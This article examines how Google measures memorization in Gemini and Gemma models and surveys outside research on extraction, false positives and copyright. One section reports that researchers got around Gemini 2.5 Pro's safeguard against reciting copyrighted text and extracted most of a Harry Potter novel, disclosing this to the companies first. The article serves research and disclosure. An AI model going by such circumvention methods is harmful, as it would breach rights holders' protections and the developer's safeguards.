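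Testing for memorization matters at least as much for an open model like Gemma 4 as it does for Gemini. Anyone can download Gemma 4 and prompt it without limits or filters, and Google can't withdraw copies already downloaded. Outsiders can test it on famous texts, as Ippolito and colleagues did with PaLM, but not on a sample of its training data.

For the newer Gemini models, Google has relied heavily on model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 Gemini cards dated 2026, including those for image and audio models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its evaluation approach and safety policies. Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, also has a longer document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its opening chapters cover safeguards, monitoring after launch, and the risk that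 people will use the model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They don't show whether Google has published a memorization rate for Gemini 4.

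## How others tested and judged the figures

Even when Google published memorization rates, nobody outside the company could check them. The reports describe the test and show how the rates changed from one model to the next, but they leave out the training data and the passages the models reproduced. Withholding the passages is reasonable, since publishing them could spread personal details or copyrighted text. But without them, outsiders can't tell whether a match was a licence notice or a page of a novel.

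Some critics have therefore applied Google's method to models with public training data, such as Pythia and OLMo, while others have tried to extract particular works from finished products, including Gemini. A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale who has written several papers with Lee, is an author of most of the work described here.

### Sampling many outputs instead of one

Google's test checks one output per prompt, under greedy decoding. Chat products usually choose tokens partly at random, so a user who repeats a prompt can get a different answer each time. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues proposed measuring how likely a passage is to appear over many attempts. Eight of the paper's nine authors, including Lee but not Cooper, listed Google or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, so this criticism of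 the standard test came largely from inside the company.

Their main example is a passage that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model almost completes. The model ranks the correct token first for 36 tokens of the suffix, but ranks the next correct token second. Greedy decoding takes the wrong token and the rest of the output diverges from the original, so the standard test would count this as a failure. But if the model gets past that token, it ranks the correct token first for the rest of the suffix. When it samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it produces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

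If a passage has probability *q* of appearing in one output, its chance of appearing at least once in *n* outputs is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For this passage, six attempts give a 65% chance and 14 give more than 90%. Researchers can find *q* without generating all those outputs, by running the true text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. This better measurement therefore takes no more computation than the greedy one.

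Hayes and colleagues tested extraction on 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, which are part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, while sampling could extract up to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. To check whether chance could explain the results, they ran the same test on 10,000 emails that the model had not trained on. It was far less likely to produce these, even with hundreds of thousands of attempts.

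The higher figures are upper limits that assume a very large number of attempts. If a passage counts only when it has at least an even chance of appearing, sampling needs more than 17 attempts per prompt to match the greedy rate. If the passage must be almost certain to appear (99.9%), it needs more than 169 attempts. The paper therefore also partly supports Google, because a greedy rate may overstate what an ordinary user sees after asking once or twice. But a thief looking for a credit card number can try many times and check each candidate elsewhere.

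The Enron emails aren't a representative sample even of Pythia's training data, so this evidence doesn't justify multiplying Gemini's rates by seven. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had a higher rate than a GPT-Neo model of similar size under greedy decoding, but a lower one under sampling. This result is more awkward for Google, because its main findings are comparisons between models. The large fall from older models to Gemma 3 would probably still appear with a different method, but small differences between neighbouring bars might not.

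In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue more broadly that most large-scale studies use simple, efficient techniques that greatly underestimate memorization.

### When a match is evidence of memorization

John Morris and colleagues argued in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) that extracting a passage from a model does not by itself prove memorization, because a model can complete some passages word for word without having trained on them. If many of Google's matches were of this kind, its rates would overstate memorization.

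Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, accept part of this argument. Two of them work at Google, and the paper thanks Lee for feedback. They propose testing every model on two sets of similar passages, one from its training data and one from outside it. The second set shows how often the model reproduces a passage by prediction alone.

Earlier researchers had searched for a prompt that would make a model produce a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and treated success as evidence of memorization. Cooper's team got the same result with Llama 2, then used the same method to make the model produce a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after it was trained. Because the method can produce text the model never saw, it can't prove that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though the model may well have done so.

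The team then applied the 50-token-prefix test to OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training data cutoff and 5,000 from 2024.

| Length of suffix | Exact matches, training passages | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10-token suffixes, about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, only one of the newer passages produced a match, and its text turned out to have been in the training data. This is good evidence for Google's choice of 50 tokens, but it covers only exact matches. The Gemma reports describe no similar comparison for near copies, which make up most of the memorized outputs from Google's newer models.

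Cooper and colleagues also separate what a model has memorized from what anyone could realistically extract. They took four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, and compared each with a newer book by the same author. They used the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token passage of the newer book as the threshold for the older one. They first removed quotations of older text from the newer books. The new *Hunger Games* novel, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen.

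By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. But only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. At the highest of the four thresholds, a passage has a probability of about 10⁻²¹, and extracting it at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Estimates of how much of one book a single model has memorized can therefore differ by a factor of more than five. Google's rate measures neither of these quantities, since it counts only what the model produces on the first greedy attempt.

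### Whole books behind a low average

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct outside test of a model in Google's reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between August and September 2025, the researchers tried to extract 13 books from Gemini and three other commercial models by supplying a sentence or two from the start of each book and having the model continue. They found a way around Gemini's safeguard against reciting copyrighted material.

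The researchers recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro for $2.44. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The longest continuous passage was 9,070 words long. As a check, they also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and recovered none of it.

The passages recovered from other books were much shorter. The longest from *The Hobbit* was 571 words, and the longest from *A Game of Thrones* was 138. Across all four models, most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The share recovered from the same *Harry Potter* book ranged from 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 95.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that a Llama model was already known to have memorized, and they used the Gemini settings that worked best on *Harry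 Potter*. They make no claim about books in general and warn against ranking the models by these results, since each model ran with different settings.

None of this contradicts the low rates in the Gemini 2.5 report. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has about 80,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens. If a model trained on 10 trillion tokens memorized a thousand novels of that length in full and nothing else, the novels would make up 100 million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. A random sample of 700,000 passages would include about seven from the novels, so the measured memorization rate would be very low even though a reader could extract all thousand novels from the model.

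The short test passages also hide the problem. A 50-token suffix is about 38 words, so the test gives the same result whether a model can reproduce one famous paragraph or 9,000 words. Reporting the longest match, or separate results for well-known books, would help readers tell these cases apart.

An average memorization rate has an advantage too, because it covers ordinary training text that no one would think to test. But a low average doesn't show that a model hasn't memorized a particular book.

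Memorization can vary just as much between books in an open model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe an earlier study in which they and others prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book. The model generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. The model named characters who weren't in the prompt, but generated a different story about them. Lemley and Cooper conclude that no general statement about how much a model memorizes holds for all its training data.

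Ahmed's team told the four companies about their findings in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Google DeepMind acknowledged the notice. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, though the paper doesn't name them where it reports this.

### Does a model contain its training data?

Google's reports also take a position, in their footnotes, on what memorization means. The wording changed with each generation of Gemma.

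*Gemma* relies on the glossary of GenLaw, the centre that Lee runs. GenLaw has used the term "memorization" broadly. Ahmed and colleagues cite its 2023 workshop report for the idea that a model has memorized an example if one can determine from the model whether it was trained on that example. In this sense, memorization is a property of the model and doesn't depend on what the model outputs.

The Gemma 2 report replaced the reference with its own definition, which it calls "very restricted", based on whether someone can get a model to generate near copies of training examples. It also says that a model does not "contain" its training data in the sense that "any arbitrary instance" could be retrieved without special software. This is easy to accept, since none of the critics here believes that a model stores all its training data. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* goes further and says it does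 not mean to imply that "there is a copy of that data in the model". It says that a model memorizes attributes of the data, which sometimes make it statistically able to generate the original text.

The probabilistic extraction paper, which Lee and Cooper both coauthored, has a similar footnote denying that models contain "bitwise or code-wise copies". This denial is compatible with Cooper's other work because it concerns the form of storage. A compressed photograph, for example, still contains the picture even though it isn't a bit-for-bit copy of the original image.

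Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that text a model has memorized is in the model, even though nobody can identify which parameters store it. They call extraction a symptom of memorization, not its cause. Before training, a model's parameters are random, and no method can extract a training passage from them. If the trained model can write out thousands of words of a novel when given its first line, that information must have entered the parameters during training.

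Some legal writers would rather judge what a model produces. Lemley and Cooper argue against several of them. Aline Larroyed argues that comparing a model to a set of files misleads copyright law. Adi Haviv and colleagues argue that extraction doesn't prove the text is in the model, because it depends too much on the prompt and on what the tester already knows. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the recognizable image appears only after a separate processing step. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction has no such step, since the model writes the text itself.

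The strength of the objection depends on how much the prompt reveals about the text that follows. It has some force against Google's test, which supplies 50 tokens to get 50 back, although OLMo's results suggest that prediction alone rarely produces an exact match of that length. It is much weaker against the book experiments, in which a sentence or two led to thousands of words.

On privacy law, the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) defines memorization by whether a model produces the same or nearly the same tokens as its training data. It treats the legality of the model itself separately from that of training or deployment, and accepts that no safeguard can rule out verbatim disclosure for every prompt.

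The difference matters a lot for copyright in practice. If a model contains a copy of a novel, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy, even if they never generate any of the book's text. This would be especially important for an open model like Gemma. If only outputs can be copies, a company could avoid much of the problem by filtering them.

Courts have so far disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics. That ruling is under appeal. An English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy. American courts have yet to decide the question, though the US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights to be a fixed copy.

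Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to treat a model as containing a work only if people can extract it in a straightforward way. They think this is the most likely reading of current law but an unsatisfying policy. Lemley discloses that he has represented AI companies in some of these cases. Under such a rule, the *Harry Potter* result would matter more than any average rate, although Google could argue that evading a safeguard isn't straightforward. The Gemma 3 footnote would matter little, because it describes how Google uses a word and isn't evidence of what the model contains.

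### The sections as disclosure

Few people have publicly judged Google's memorization sections as a form of transparency. Reactions to the PaLM section from 2022 are hard to find, apart from the mention in Lee's own slides. Broader ratings, such as Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, cover many kinds of disclosure, so a company's total score is a weak measure of its disclosure about memorization.

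Most of the available judgements concern the method. Hayes and colleagues warn that extraction rates measured with greedy decoding in model reports, including Google's, could differ substantially from what users experience. Lemley and Cooper make a similar point about published estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training data. They write that each estimate, though it sounds authoritative, is an average from one extraction procedure applied to particular models and data.

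Many of these critics have worked with Lee. Cooper and Grimmelmann have both written with her about copyright and generative AI, and Lemley and Percy Liang, an author of the book study, are among her co-authors on a 2026 paper about near-verbatim extraction. The number of papers therefore overstates how many independent groups have examined Google's figures. These ties don't make the criticism less sound, and the critics' willingness to criticize a test that Lee helped create counts in their favour.

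Google disclosed a lot about memorization compared with other large developers. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists earlier reports that include a memorization rate, and the only one from another company is Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3. Hayes and colleagues give a similar list that adds the Pythia models. Neither list includes anything from OpenAI, where Lee now works, or from Anthropic. Ahmed and colleagues cite both companies' safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text but cite no measured rate from either. The lists may be incomplete, and both predate the newest models, but the researchers who compiled them had good reason to include comparable figures from competitors.

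Developers also run the test differently, which makes their published rates even harder to compare. The Pythia researchers, for example, used prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens instead of 50. Anyone who doubts a result for Pythia or OLMo can download the training data and repeat the test, which is not possible for Gemini or Gemma.
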